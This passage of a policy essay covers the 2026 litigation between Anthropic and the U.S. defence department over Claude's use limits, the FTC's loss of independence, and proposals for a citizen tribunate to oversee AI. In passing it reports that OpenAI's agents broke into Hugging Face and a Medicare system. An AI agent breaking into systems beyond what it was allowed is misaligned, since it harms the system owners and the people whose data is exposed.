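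On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

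The department had a serious argument, since voters elect the president who commands the armed forces but not the companies that supply them. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. If Anthropic is right about the law, a promise to obey it offers little protection until Congress updates it.

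Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes against it. On 26 March, 27 days after the president's order, Judge Rita Lin (2026) in California temporarily blocked the measures before her but left the department free to stop buying Claude. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and broken the first statute. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three measures she was reviewing.

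The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the second statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

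The courts also drew different conclusions about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department had installed it, could not see how the department used it, and could enforce its two limits only as terms of a contract. The majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would do so again. Both could be right, because a supplier with no access to an installed model can still train a refusal into the next version before delivering it. The judges had to weigh this possibility without an independent body to test the models.

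After these rulings, the department could keep Claude out of defence work, but the broader ban remained unlawful. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, warning that companies could be punished for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

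The litigation is good evidence that courts can at least partly protect a company that criticises the government, and can do so within weeks. The public gains less from it, because neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department can look for a supplier that does not object. Contracts that forbid particular uses are also hard to enforce, since suppliers may be unable to see what the department does with their models.

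### Investigators whom the president can dismiss

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI that month, after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers from American companies, so it is better placed than the Australian committee to find out what a developer does not want to disclose.

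The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is less independent than Congress intended. Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats because they did not fit his administration's priorities. This left two commissioners, both Republicans, as The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes.

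In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction on the president's power to fire Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the FTC carries out the law, that the Constitution gives this power to the president, and that he cannot answer for officials he cannot remove. The ruling overturned what remained of a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same restriction. It left open whether the Federal Reserve and offices without executive power may keep similar protection against firing.

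The majority's argument about accountability deserves weight, because an official whom nobody can dismiss may serve the industry she regulates or her friends in Congress, and voters cannot remove her. But voters can punish a president only every four years, long enough for 12 doublings at the recent pace. In the meantime he can fire commissioners who investigate a company he likes or refuse to investigate one he dislikes. The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic while the administration is fighting that company in court. The timing is not evidence that one caused the other, but commissioners no longer have the job security that could have reassured people who suspect a connection.

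The decision makes other overseers more important. State attorneys general do not work for the president, so California, New York and Illinois can enforce their laws even if federal agencies lose interest. Congress can also add investigators to its own audit office, but they could only report their findings, because enforcing the law belongs to the executive.

### Would a tribunate have done better?

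McCormick's tribunes would have had nothing to veto in the Medicare case, because no government had ordered the break-in. They would have heard about the breach when OpenAI chose to send its email, or later if the agency kept quiet. Their referendum could have created a duty to report such incidents, but Australia's parliament was already moving towards such a duty, and a referendum campaign would have taken months.

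They could have done more in the dispute over Claude, where their one veto a year against an executive order might have cancelled the president's ban within days. Anthropic waited 27 days for a judge. But the government took at least four measures against the company, three of them through Hegseth, so a single veto would have left most of the damage in place. Vermeule's objection that one veto cannot stop two bad laws also applies to executive actions.

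The referendum would have been more valuable here. Neither the courts nor Congress had decided whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, and people can judge that question of principle without knowing how to train a model.

*Trump v. Slaughter* is a harder test. The tribunes could veto one Supreme Court decision a year, so they could have restored the FTC's independence, which no lower court or ordinary law could do, and the president could not dismiss them for it. But the same power would let them cancel a ruling that protected an unpopular company from an angry president, and Judge Lin's decision might one day reach the Supreme Court.

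Excluding the rich would have made little difference in any of these cases. The delays came from missing information, unclear duties and slow procedures. A lottery open to everyone would have made the tribunes just as independent of the president, and ordinary conflict-of-interest rules could cover any members who owned shares in AI companies.

A citizens' assembly would have been too slow for the emergencies, and its advice would not have been binding. It would suit a dispute that people can foresee. The department made its demand in the autumn of 2025, and talks collapsed about five months later. Nobody convened an assembly in that time, but one like Ireland's could have heard from soldiers, engineers and civil liberties lawyers and told Congress where the public stood.

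Speed is a problem for every citizen body proposed so far. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold during a tribune's one-year term. Vergara's local assemblies could need up to 20 months for a national motion, and in that time it would grow 32-fold.

### Staff, information and emergency powers

A tribunate would therefore need staff who serve longer than its members. Some of the work would involve classified information, and the government took 18 months to vet Anthropic before allowing it to support classified projects. Vetting one person is different and often quicker, but if it took even six months, a tribune would spend half her term waiting. Permanent staff with clearances could examine military systems and contracts and brief the members in closed session. Replacing half the tribunes every six months, instead of all of them once a year,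 would also mean that some members always had experience of the previous case.

Fifty-one amateurs who depend on a permanent staff of 100 engineers may end up approving whatever the engineers recommend, and AI companies would be glad to hire those engineers when they leave. Banning them from taking such jobs for two years would help, though it would make recruitment harder and more expensive.

The Australian case suggests which rights to information matter most. The tribunate should receive incident reports directly from developers, at the same time as the government, so that a minister and a company cannot agree to withhold them. It should be able to summon executives, demand documents, and hear from employees without their employer's knowledge. It would also need computing power, or a right to use the developer's, because people cannot read 50 petabytes of records unaided.

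An emergency power could let 34 of the 51 tribunes suspend, for 14 days, a government measure or a change to an AI system that much of the country relied on. The suspension would end automatically unless a court extended it, and it would not use up one of the year's vetoes. If the tribunes had suspended the measures against Anthropic in February, the company would have had two weeks to get a court hearing without first losing its customers.

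The power to pause should only stop changes and never shut down a system in use, or a pause could leave a hospital without its telephones. Even with this limit, a company that had bribed enough tribunes could freeze an inspection for two weeks and use the time to delete evidence. Inspections would therefore need to be exempt, and courts would need to be able to lift a pause within a day.

An ordinary legislature could give most of these powers to one of its own committees without amending the constitution or deciding who counts as rich. If the Australian committee had been entitled to a copy of OpenAI's email, it could have learned of the breach nine days before the prime minister's office did.
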